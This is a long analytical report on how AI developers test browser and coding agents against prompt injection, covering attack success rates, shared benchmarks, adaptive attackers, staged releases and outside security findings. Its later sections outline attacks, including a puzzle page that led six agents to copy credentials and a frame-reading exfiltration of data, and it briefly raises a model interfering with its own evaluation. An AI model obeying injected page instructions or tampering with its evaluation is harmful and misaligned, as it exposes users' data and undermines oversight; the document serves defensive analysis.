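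A test with no successes doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. If the true rate were 2.3% of scenarios, a test with 129 scenarios would produce no successes about 5% of the time, so 2.3% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of scenarios gives a quick estimate of this limit. Dividing by the 1,290 attempts would give 0.2%, but that limit isn't valid because ten attempts on the same page are not ten independent tests. Anthropic also saw no successes with the model's reasoning off, but that run used the same 129 scenarios, so it doesn't halve the limit.

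Even a rate this low can matter for a popular product. Suppose users' agents open ten million pages a day and one page in 100,000 contains an attack like those in the test. The agents would meet 100 attacks a day, and at a success rate of 2.3%, about two would succeed. The test cannot show whether the true number is two or zero.

The limit applies only to attacks like those Anthropic used, which may not have been tailored to Opus 5. In July, Anthropic described the browser test as adaptive. It dropped that description in its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1, where it explained that testers had generated the attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models. If the July attacks had the same origin, the zero shows that attacks developed on an older model did not carry over to Opus 5 with auto mode, but it does not show what someone could achieve by working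 against that combination directly.

The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, credited the model, but Anthropic's other results from the same test suggest that auto mode deserves more of the credit. These results are for models with reasoning on.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
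|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.9% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded about eight times as often per attempt as attacks on Opus 5, but neither model had any failures with auto mode. For Opus 4.8, auto mode reduced the share of successful attempts from 31.5% to 0.08%, or one in 1,290. Opus 5 improved greatly on Opus 4.8, but Sonnet 5 was already stronger without safeguards.

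Claude Cowork, the product in the test, always uses the probes but does not always use auto mode. Anthropic published no browser result for the probes alone. When a user leaves auto mode off, their protection therefore falls somewhere between the last two columns, but the published results don't show where.

Anthropic repeated the test for Fable 5.1 in September with 110 scenarios. Without safeguards, 2.6% of attempts succeeded, across 10 scenarios. With auto mode, none did, so the upper limit is about 2.7%. That limit is higher than the one for Opus 5 only because the test was smaller. One attack got past auto mode against the earlier Claude Fable 5, in a scenario Anthropic considered low severity. Anthropic has since released a newer model, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the September figures no longer cover its latest product.

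### A benchmark shared between developers

When each developer designs its own test, readers cannot compare one company's rate with another's. Gray Swan tried to solve this by building an indirect prompt injection benchmark with several AI developers and two government bodies, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. It drew the attacks from public competitions, removed duplicates and kept those that worked against several models. The version in Opus 5's card has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and computer use. The attackers' goals include stealing or destroying data and making unauthorised payments.

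The main figure is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. It was 2.0% for Opus 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For a single attempt, the figures were 0.2%, 0.5% and 3.1%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards. Any such safeguards could only have helped Anthropic's competitors, so they do not explain Claude's lead.

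A shared benchmark prevents a developer from choosing only attacks that its own model resists. Keeping the test secret can also stop a developer from training a model on it, though this makes a bad result harder to fix. On ART, Gray Swan's previous benchmark, attackers with 100 attempts succeeded 21.7% of the time against Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning on and 14.8% with it off. Anthropic had expected reasoning to help the model resist attacks, but it could not investigate properly because it had no access to the scenarios or the model's answers.

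Gray Swan's benchmark also tends to favor models that were absent from the competition where its attacks were collected, because participants tailor their attacks to the models they are given. Anthropic warned in July that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was not directly comparable for this reason, and in September it stopped reporting results for models that participants had targeted. This makes the comparison fairer, but every remaining model is now tested with attacks designed for other models.

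The benchmark also changes over time. By September it had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and Opus 5's rate over 15 attempts had risen from 2.0% to 4.8%. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0%, and the best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2%. Fable 5.1's rate was almost four-fifths lower than Opus 5's on the same version, but would seem only half as high if compared with Opus 5's old 2.0%. In September, OpenAI reported 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a Gray Swan set of 1,810 attacks, compared with the 20.0% in Anthropic's July card.

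Changes in scoring can matter even more. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that attackers with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. In February, Anthropic reported 16.5% for the same model and number of attempts on ART. By then, Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected some grading errors, and Anthropic was counting only injections by third parties, not attacks by users.

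Anthropic has since stopped reporting ART because its models had scored nearly perfectly for several releases. A benchmark with scores that high can still show that a new feature has made a model much worse, but it can no longer show which of two good models is safer.

### When the attacker adapts

A fixed test shows whether known attacks still work, but a real attacker can study a defence and design a new attack against it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues used automated search and human red-teamers to adapt attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

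The paper shows that an attack success rate near zero on old attacks is poor evidence about new ones, but not that every defence will fail. Anthropic cites the paper in its system cards to explain why it uses adaptive tests.

Anthropic's September results show how much an attack success rate depends on the attacker. Gray Swan had made a stronger version of Shade by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic reported results for both versions on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. This table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with reasoning on.

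| Model | Old attacker, no probes | New attacker, no probes | Old attacker, probes | New attacker, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 0.4% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 2.1% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 0.1% | 15.8% |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the old attacker, but much less safe than Fable 5.1 against the new one. The probes stopped most attempts against Opus 5, but the new attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. A team that relied on the old result to approve a coding feature would have badly overestimated how well Opus 5 could withstand a determined attacker.

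Anthropic regards the new test as a stress test, not a forecast. Shade trained on the same 40 scenarios that it later attacked, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the victim's exact setup and risks detection with every attempt. These are good reasons to expect lower success rates in practice. But an attacker can often install the same product and practise on similar tasks before approaching a victim, so an attack that takes 200 attempts in a test may give the victim fewer than 200 chances to notice it.

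The test was also easier than it could have been, because Gray Swan had trained the old attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged against the latest ones. An attacker trained on the latest model might do better. Anthropic used to report a live competition in which people attacked its newest model directly, which is closer to that kind of test, but it was still setting up the competition for Opus 5 when it published the card.

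The September results also showed a problem that testing the model alone would have missed. Fable 5.1 has a filter for dangerous hacking requests that passes some of them to the older Opus 4.8. With the new attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered, so those may have contained weaker attacks. Even so, a filter meant to guard against dangerous hacking put users at greater risk by switching them to a model that was easier to hijack.

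Some later defences have held up better against adaptive attackers. OpenAI's dots agents, for example, resisted every email from an automated attacker, although human red-teamers found other weaknesses. So even an adaptive test can overstate a defence's strength if the attacker is not skilled enough. When a developer prevents a harm by restricting what the agent can do, testers have to look for a way round the restriction, and a single success matters more than the percentage.

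### A checklist for a published rate

A reader can use these questions to decide how much weight a rate deserves:

- **What does the percentage count?** Turn it back into a number of attempts or scenarios if possible. A fall from 78.6% to 57.1% sounds more precise than a fall from 11 scenarios to 8.
- **How many attempts did the attacker get?** Compare two rates per scenario only if the number is the same.
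- **How many scenarios were there?** If none failed, divide three by that number to find roughly the highest rate that the result allows.
- **Does the test cover the new feature's surface?** ChatGPT agent's near-perfect score in a text-only browser did not carry over to its visual browser.
- **Which safeguards were on, and will users have them?** If a protection is optional, the developer should also publish the result without it.
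- **Which model answered?** If the product can switch to another model, the test should allow it to do so.
- **Did the attacker practise on this model, with these safeguards on?** Some developers call a test adaptive when the attacker adapted only to earlier models.
- **Has the test changed since the older figure?** Gray Swan discovered in 2026 that some runs labelled as having reasoning off had actually left it on. Opus 5's computer-use rate without reasoning was 0.39% of attempts in July and 3.57% in September, after the correction.
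- **What did the successful attacks achieve?** One stolen access key can do more damage than many changes to the wording of a summary.
- **How often do the safeguards block harmless work?** In February, Anthropic introduced browser safeguards that raised 15 times fewer false alarms. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 3 of 389 scenarios with the new safeguards, compared with 1 with the old ones. That may be a good trade, but a reader can judge it only if the developer publishes both figures.

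## Releasing in stages and setting conditions for expansion

Even a careful test covers only the attacks and tasks that somebody thought to include. In a staged release, the developer opens a feature to successively larger groups and sets conditions for each expansion, so that failures the tests missed appear while few people are exposed. This works only if the developer notices the failures and can still withdraw or restrict the feature.

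### From GPT-2 to research previews

OpenAI made staged release widely known in 2019 with GPT-2, a text-generating model. Because OpenAI was worried about misuse, it released only the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the intervals gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. In August, OpenAI said that findings from its research partners or malicious use of the version it had just published might change its plan to release the largest one.

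OpenAI set no threshold for either condition. It also had little control, because anyone who had downloaded a version could keep it, and OpenAI knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. CSET reports that one independent researcher said he would publish his own copy in defiance of OpenAI. By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

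Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranked six levels of access from most closed to most open: fully closed systems, staged release, hosted access, access for programmers, downloadable models and fully open systems. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can monitor users and revoke their access, but it cannot do so once they have downloaded the model. A leak can cut a planned sequence short. Stability AI began by hosting its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but somebody leaked the model 12 days later. Solaiman found no standard interval between stages, and noted that substantial research into a system's effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

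Developers today usually stage a research preview by gradually adding users, not by releasing larger versions of the model. Because they host the model, they can also cut back or withdraw access. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that in June 2026 Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, days after unveiling them, to comply with a US government directive.

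### Conditions that researchers have proposed

Several recent proposals for AI agents borrow two methods from software engineering. In shadow mode, a new version processes real work, but its decisions are not carried out. In a canary release, it handles a small share of real work while the old version handles the rest. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) places these methods after offline tests and stress tests in an isolated environment. It also recommends replaying past incidents and red-team attacks after every change to the model, its memory policy or its tools.

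*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists ways to limit a canary release besides capping the number of users, such as restricting which kinds of tools the agent may use, how many times it may use them and what data it can reach. For an agent that can change records, the paper suggests that shadow mode or human approval may be safer than letting it act on its own.

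Some proposals set numerical thresholds for each step. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025), which covers agents that help release software, gives an agent the most autonomy after a 95% success rate and no policy violations over 100 deployments. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) requires 30 days without an unauthorised or unlogged action and a successful rehearsal of revoking the agents' authority. If one condition fails, the transition stops.

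These conditions are clear enough for an outsider to check, but meeting them is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If 100 deployments produce no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three (three divided by the number of tests, when none fail). Interpreting 30 days without a violation requires knowing how many actions the agents took and how many of those gave them an opportunity to break a rule.

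### Claude's browser extension

Anthropic released its Claude browser extension in stages and published the dates and some of its test results. The extension lets Claude read pages, click links and fill in forms in the user's browser, using accounts the user is already logged in to. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced the first stage, a pilot with 1,000 subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan, on 26 August 2025.

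Anthropic blocked Claude from financial services, adult content and pirated content. Claude also had to ask before high-risk actions such as publishing, making purchases or sharing personal data. Before the pilot, Anthropic had tested prompt injections in 123 cases representing 29 scenarios. In one, an email that claimed to come from the user's employer got Claude to delete the user's messages without asking. The attack success rate was 23.6% without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Anthropic does not say what these are percentages of, but no whole number of the 123 cases rounds to 11.2%, so that figure probably averages repeated runs.

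All these tests used an experimental mode in which Claude asked for confirmation less often, so users who kept the normal confirmations had some extra protection. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as instructions hidden in a tab's title, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic did not publish the number of attacks in that set, so readers cannot estimate how far above zero the true rate might have been.

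Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, credited Anthropic for devoting most of its announcement to the risks but considered an 11.2% failure rate catastrophic. He expected the whole idea of an agent in a browser extension to prove "fatally flawed".

The table follows the later steps, using Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) and its announcements.

| Date | Who had access | Main new abilities | Attack success rate published with the step |
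|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | Reads and acts on web pages | 11.2% with safeguards |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Long tasks that continue while the user is in another tab | None in the release notes |
| 29 September 2025 | Everyone on the Max waitlist | Works across several tabs | None in the release notes |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Scheduled tasks; one approval for a whole plan | 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards |
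| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans | Control from Claude's desktop and coding products | None in the release notes |
| 26 August 2026 | All paid plans, no longer as a beta | Automatic approval of actions, on by default | 0% to 0.3% for newer models with all safeguards |

Most steps enlarged the group of users and the agent's abilities at the same time. If more complaints had arrived after 16 September, Anthropic would have had to work out whether the larger group or the longer tasks had caused them. But by the last step, every paying customer could already use the extension, so the main change was that Claude no longer needed a person's approval for each action.

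Anthropic also changed the default model twice during the rollout, to Sonnet 4.5 in September and to the smaller Haiku 4.5 in October. The attack rates from August were therefore for a different model than the one most users had by late October.

### Why the published rates do not form a trend

The figures 23.6%, 11.2%, 1.4% and 0% come from three different tests, so comparing them doesn't establish that Anthropic had almost solved the problem in a year.

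In its November 2025 test, Anthropic used an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. The safeguards from the August launch reduced the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved safeguards reduced it to 1.4%. Haiku 4.5, which users could also choose, had a rate of 2.4% with the improved safeguards. Anthropic cited these improvements as a reason for opening the extension to all Max subscribers, but warned that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk.

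By August 2026, no attack in the original test succeeded against Anthropic's newer models, even without the additional safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* therefore introduced a harder test, with attacks from professional red-teamers. Anthropic also ran it on Opus 4.5, so readers can compare results for the same model and generation of safeguards across the two tests.

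| Test of Opus 4.5 | No extra safeguards | Best safeguards of November 2025 | Share of successful attacks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8.0% | 1.4% | 83% |
| August 2026 | 17.6% | 16.7% | 5% |

The attacks were stronger, and Anthropic had also changed its grading and turned on extended reasoning, which it had left off in November, so the jump from 1.4% to 16.7% does not mean that the product had become less safe. When Anthropic opened the extension to every paying customer in December 2025, the most recent published test suggested that its safeguards stopped most attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But the table shows that the same generation of safeguards would have stopped very few of the harder attacks.

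Comparisons within a single test are still useful. In the August 2026 test, Opus 5 had a rate of 3.8% without extra safeguards, compared with 17.6% for Opus 4.5. With auto mode on, the rate was zero for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Fable 5. These results are good evidence of improvement against these attacks, but they don't measure how much safer users were than in August 2025.

### Faults that the attack tests did not cover

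The published rates concern hostile content on web pages. After the extension reached more people, outside researchers found ordinary software flaws in it, which an injection test would be unlikely to reveal.

On 26 December 2025, eight days after the extension opened to all paid plans, the security company Koi reported that any website could send Claude instructions as if the user had typed them. This was possible because the extension's list of trusted addresses was too broad and another company's software on one of those addresses had a flaw. Anthropic confirmed the report within a day and fixed the extension in 20 days, but people with older versions remained at risk until the other company fixed its software on 19 February 2026. Anthropic still called the extension a beta when, by Koi's count, it had over three million users.

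The next faults involved other browser extensions. CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* reports that LayerX, another security company, found that any extension could give Claude orders, even one without special permissions. LayerX reported this to Anthropic on 27 April 2026, and Anthropic issued a fix nine days later. The researchers could still take control in some cases and called the fix partial.

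TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* (2026) covers two related faults that Manifold Security reported on 21 May. One let another extension fake a click to start any of nine preset tasks, such as reading the user's Gmail. Manifold found both faults still present on 7 July, after eight more releases. Anthropic had closed the first report because it was already tracking the broader problem. It classed the second as informational because only its own systems were supposed to use the affected function.

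The fake-click fault scored 7.7 on a common ten-point severity scale by default, but 9.6 if the user let Claude act without approval. A team that plans to give an agent more independence therefore needs to reassess every open fault first, including those it had decided could wait.

Similar problems continued after the extension left beta. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described an attack that affected Claude in Chrome and several competitors. In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* showed that a malicious extension could use Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks to Claude's desktop app, to run commands on the user's computer or on another computer logged in to the same account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other features share the design. A test of the browser extension alone would have missed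 the Dispatch attack, because the damage happened through another product.

### What to decide at each step

The developer's own staff are often the first to use a new feature. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that companies often stage public releases, but could not determine whether they also stage internal ones. Internal staging matters because employees may connect an untested agent to confidential code or customer records.

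For the pilot, Anthropic asked for users who were comfortable with Claude acting on their behalf and whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. Choosing such users reduces the harm from early failures, but they may be more careful than later customers. A team should therefore include some ordinary users before it relies on the results, perhaps using test accounts instead of their own.

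The developer also has to decide which sites and actions to allow. Anthropic originally blocked financial sites, but its guide *Use Claude in Chrome safely* now lists them as sites Claude may open after asking permission. The guide advises against using Claude to manage financial accounts and does not explain why the block ended. Publishing the condition for removing such a restriction would let users judge whether the developer had met it.

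Some features should not be turned on together, even if each passed its own test. OpenAI, for example, launched ChatGPT agent with memory off and a restricted terminal. Anthropic moved in the other direction in August 2026, when *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* announced that the user's connectors would work in the browser and that a task begun there could continue in the desktop app. A staged release of such a change needs tests that start in one part of the product and end in another.

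The team should also decide what to log. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends recording the exact version, the dates, the amount of use, any alerts and the reason for any rollback. For a browser agent, the log should also include how many suspected attacks the agent encountered, since a month without a successful attack is little evidence of safety if the agent encountered no attacks.

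Such logs reduce users' privacy, because the program that checks Claude's actions has access to the latest screenshot and Anthropic can keep a copy. A preview should therefore have its own limits on who may read the logs and how long the company keeps them.

The team must also decide in advance what will stop an expansion, because a developer that chooses a threshold only after an incident will have an incentive to judge the incident minor. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) recommends putting the stopping criteria in the operating agreement and halting expansion if quality keeps falling, even when the agent appears to be handling more cases.

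A rollback also has to reach every copy of the product. Koi's report shows why releasing a new version isn't enough, so the developer also needs a way to disable a function from its own servers. A rollback won't by itself recall a sent email or recover a payment, so the team needs a plan to warn affected users, revoke stolen access keys and reverse transactions where possible.

### Trusted access, bug bounties and high-security modes

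A trusted-access programme limits a system to people or organisations the developer has approved. In June 2026, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of partners that the US government had approved. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI believed the model did not cross its own risk threshold, but acknowledged that combining it with other tools might create unforeseen risks. The company did not want this kind of government approval to become the long-term default.

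Trusted access works best when the user might be the attacker, as in a jailbreak. It protects much less against prompt injection, because a trustworthy user's agent still reads pages that strangers wrote. Limiting who has access there reduces the number of possible victims but doesn't remove the attackers.

The developer chooses who gets early access, and testers may fear losing it if they publish embarrassing results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" make the choice instead. Such a board would help most where early users are also meant to be independent auditors.

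A bug bounty pays outsiders who find and report faults. It attracts people with skills that ordinary early users lack. Koi, for example, reported its finding through Anthropic's programme. But a bounty protects users only if the company accepts the report and fixes the fault. Anthropic treated one of Manifold's findings as informational, and OpenAI closed Rehberger's first report on ChatGPT's memory. A company that adds an agent should therefore state in advance that its bounty covers prompt injection, memory and interactions between features.

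A high-security mode lets users turn off risky functions. OpenAI offered one, Lockdown Mode, to organisations in February 2026 and to personal accounts in June (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). It turns off or limits live browsing, images in responses, deep research, agent mode, live connectors and file downloads. Browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so no request leaves OpenAI's network for an attacker to intercept.

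The mode protects only people who know they need it. OpenAI says most users don't need it, so most will keep the riskier settings. OpenAI also displays an "Elevated Risk" label for features whose risks the industry has not fully addressed. It will remove the label when it decides that security advances have reduced the risk enough for general use, but it gives no figure that others could use to check that decision.

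### A sample expansion rule

Real use produces little evidence about rare attacks. Suppose a preview has 1,000 users, each of whom opens 50 pages a day through the agent, and one page in 100,000 contains an attack. In 30 days, the users would open 1.5 million pages but encounter only about 15 attacks. An agent that failed against one attack in twenty would still have a 46% chance of resisting all 15.

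By the rule of three, even 1,000 relevant exposures without a failure would only put an upper limit of about 0.3% on the failure rate. At the hypothetical rate above, 1,000 users would take more than five years to encounter that many attacks. Some successful attacks would also go unnoticed, so a lack of complaints does not show that there were no failures.

The developer can fill the gap by planting attacks. Testers run the released version in accounts they control and direct it to hostile pages they have built, which puts no customer at risk. The next table uses the same invented figures to show how the required evidence might grow with the size of the group. The last column assumes the attacks' true success rate is as high as the planted test allows.

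| Users | Real attacks met in 30 days | Different planted attacks, all of which must fail | Upper limit on success rate | Possible successful attacks in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 300 | 1% | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 150 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 4.5 |

The possible harm still grows, because the number of users grows faster than the number of tests. Few teams could write 10,000 different attacks, and slight variations on one page would not count as separate tests. In later stages, a developer would therefore have to limit what a successful attack can do, for example by preventing the agent from paying a new recipient.

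A complete rule for a browser agent could then read as follows. The thresholds are a starting point for discussion, and a company should adjust them to the harm its feature could cause.

1. Enlarge the group or add abilities, but never both in the same step. Start each major new ability with 1,000 users.
2. Stay at each step for at least 30 days on a version whose model and safeguards do not change.
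3. Expand only if the agent resists every planted attack the table requires, including attacks that testers adapted to this version.
4. Review a random sample of 3,000 ordinary tasks, with the users' consent. Expand only if none contains a serious action that the user did not authorise.
5. Expand only if the safeguards interrupt fewer than one harmless task in 100, so that users have less reason to turn them off.
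6. Do not expand while a serious security fault remains open. If the team cannot fix one within 14 days, it switches off the affected function until it can.
7. After any confirmed theft of data or money, switch off the function involved within an hour and return to the previous step. Start the 30 days and the tests again after the fix.

This rule would have slowed Anthropic's rollout. The extension went from 1,000 users to 10,000 in three weeks while gaining new abilities. The fault that Koi found took 20 days to fix, so the affected function would have been off for at least the last six of those days. The faults that Manifold found would have blocked any expansion while they remained open.

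The rule is probably too strict about minor attacks. Fable 5's 0.3% attack success rate would have kept it out of the final step, even though Anthropic considered the successful attacks minor. A developer could allow minor successes if it defined "minor" before the test and had someone outside the product team apply the definition.

### Whether customers should be the testers

Critics can reasonably object that a preview turns customers into testers. Engadget's *Claude's Chrome plugin is now available to all paid users* reports that the early users of Claude's extension were Max subscribers, on a plan it listed at $200 a month. Under Anthropic's safety guide, users are responsible for everything Claude does for them in the browser, including purchases and messages. People who exchange emails with a tester are also exposed to risk, without being asked for their consent.

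Competition gives companies a reason to move quickly. When Anthropic announced the pilot, it wrote that other browser agents were already emerging, which made its safety work "especially urgent". The public record does not show whether safety results or competition determined the date of each step. OpenAI's one-month delay of ChatGPT's voice mode in 2024 suggests that companies can postpone releases, but Anthropic went from starting its pilot to including all paying customers in less than four months.

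Anthropic replies that internal tests cannot reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the ways hostile content appears. It also adds attacks found through real-world monitoring to the library it uses for training, though it has not published how many the monitoring found. This is a good argument for a small preview but a weaker one for a beta with three million users, where a serious fault would affect more than a few people.

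The faults in Claude's extension also suggest that a developer could learn some of these lessons without exposing customers to risk. Security researchers found the faults by examining the software and building demonstrations, which they could have done in test accounts before any customer installed it. The developer could invite such researchers first, pay them for their findings and fix what they report. It could then use the customer preview to find problems that depend on ordinary use, such as misunderstood requests or warnings that people stop reading.

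## Judging whether testing keeps pace with releases

Anthropic's browser extension went from a small pilot to every paying customer in less than four months, and outsiders were still finding new ways to attack it nearly a year after the pilot began. Whether testing had fallen behind depends on the standard used. A few late discoveries are weak evidence that it had, because no test finds everything. Testing keeps pace if, before a feature reaches large numbers of people, developers usually find the serious faults it introduces and fix or block them.

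### Five measures

No single number can settle the question, but five would help.

| Measure | Sign that testing keeps pace | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Testing time per release | Skilled testers get more time when a feature can do more harm | Automated tests can cover more in fewer days |
| Share of surfaces with published results | Each new way into the product has its own result | A developer may test a surface and publish nothing |
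| Faults found before and after launch | Most serious faults turn up before launch | Many more people look for faults after launch |
| Time to repair | Days, even for faults that outsiders report | A quick fix may be partial |
| Attack success rates across product generations | Rates fall on the same test | The attacks may be old, or aimed at other models |

ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, shows how hard it is to judge whether testing keeps pace with releases. Hostile content could reach it through a text browser, a visual browser, a terminal and connectors. OpenAI published prompt injection scores for the two browsers but no separate score for the terminal or the connectors, so its results covered two of the four surfaces. Outsiders could make the same count for other products. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry lists the risks OpenAI evaluated by category (such as jailbreaks),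 not by surface.

Before launch, red-teamers made 16 submissions that exceeded OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk, and FAR.AI found three partial weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks, each a single technique that defeats the safeguards on many different requests. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), US government testers found two more faults, apparently after launch.

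The ratio of 26 findings before launch to 2 afterwards does not show that testing caught most hijacking faults. All 26 earlier findings concern biological misuse, whereas the two later ones are faults that let an attacker hijack the agent. Security organisations also looked for injections before launch, but OpenAI did not publish how many they found, so the public can count only the hijacking faults that came to light afterwards.

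### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time it gave testers. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises the report, which said that GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers of the o3 model had days. People involved said testing had become less thorough and had too few resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers got less than a week and that one of them called the change reckless.

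When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, with its emphasis on automated evaluations.

OpenAI's point about method is reasonable, because a program can repeat overnight tests that once took people weeks. The number of days also doesn't show how many people were working. OpenAI counts more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns on its biological safeguards in 2025, so a short test of one model does not mean every risk got little attention.

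Some attacks still take a skilled person time to develop. The US government testers at first thought the two faults they had found in ChatGPT agent were useless to an attacker, and worked out how to exploit both only after further analysis. A tester with less than a week might have stopped at the first conclusion.

Anthropic may face similar pressure. VentureBeat reports that the company used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software testing that same model because time was short. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could interfere with its own evaluation this way, but saw no sign that Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals and did not consider the risk significant.

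The evidence on published reports is easier to check, but it concerns disclosure more than testing. OpenAI opened deep research to Pro subscribers in early February 2025 and published the system card about three weeks later, on 25 February. OpenAI writes that it tested the feature before launch and used the time before a wider release for more human and automated testing. That is a defensible use of a staged release, but the card does not date its injection tests, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI already knew the low failure rates it reports when the first subscribers began using the feature. Those subscribers had no card to consult, and OpenAI never published one for GPT-4.1.

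### Outside tests of AI browsers

The strongest evidence that testing lags comes from browser agents, which several groups outside the companies examined in 2026.

LayerX built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and asked six products to solve it: ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude extension. Once an agent had accepted that wrong answers were correct in the game, the page instructed it to go to the user's private code repository and copy what it found there. All six copied the login credentials and handed them over. According to LayerX, the agents stopped applying their safety rules because they took the exercise for fiction.

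LayerX lists the fault as fixed in Atlas, while Perplexity closed the report without acting and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not reply. Anthropic tried to fix its extension, but the attack still worked.

All six agents failed LayerX's test, but that is less informative than it sounds. LayerX used one scenario, with a harmless file in a test account, and did not publish how many attempts each agent needed. It sent most of its reports in October 2025, but the research became news only in June 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*), so the result describes products from eight months earlier. Still, one puzzle was enough to defeat Atlas, which had launched that same October.

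In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested whether the same-origin policy constrains the AI agents in seven browsers. Browsers have followed this rule since 1995. It stops one website from reading another's content, even if the second site appears in a frame inside the first, but an agent that can see the whole screen may not be bound by it. The researchers built test sites on two domains and checked by hand what each agent could read and do.

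Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude's extension and Comet all let the agent read a frame from another site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the full data theft on Atlas. A hostile page displayed a second site in a frame and instructed the agent to include that site's content in any summary, then type the summary into a form that submitted itself to the attacker. The other three products met the conditions for the same attack, which would still require a successful injection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not try sophisticated injections, so they cannot say how often one would succeed.

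Brave, Edge and Firefox did not give their agents the content of frames. Firefox's agent was the least risky of the seven and the least capable. It received only the text of the main page, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise it. Edge was less consistent. It ignored frames, but its agent was the only one that read other sites' tabs without asking.

The researchers gave every company more than 60 days' notice. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say Brave, Google and Microsoft replied thoughtfully. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain a complete injection attack, although the researchers regard their Atlas demonstration as one. Anthropic and Firefox did not reply. A later University of Washington article adds that Perplexity also declined the report. In that article, Kohlbrenner says "Browser agents aren't ready for the public", and Roesner attributes the agents' release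 to competitive pressure.

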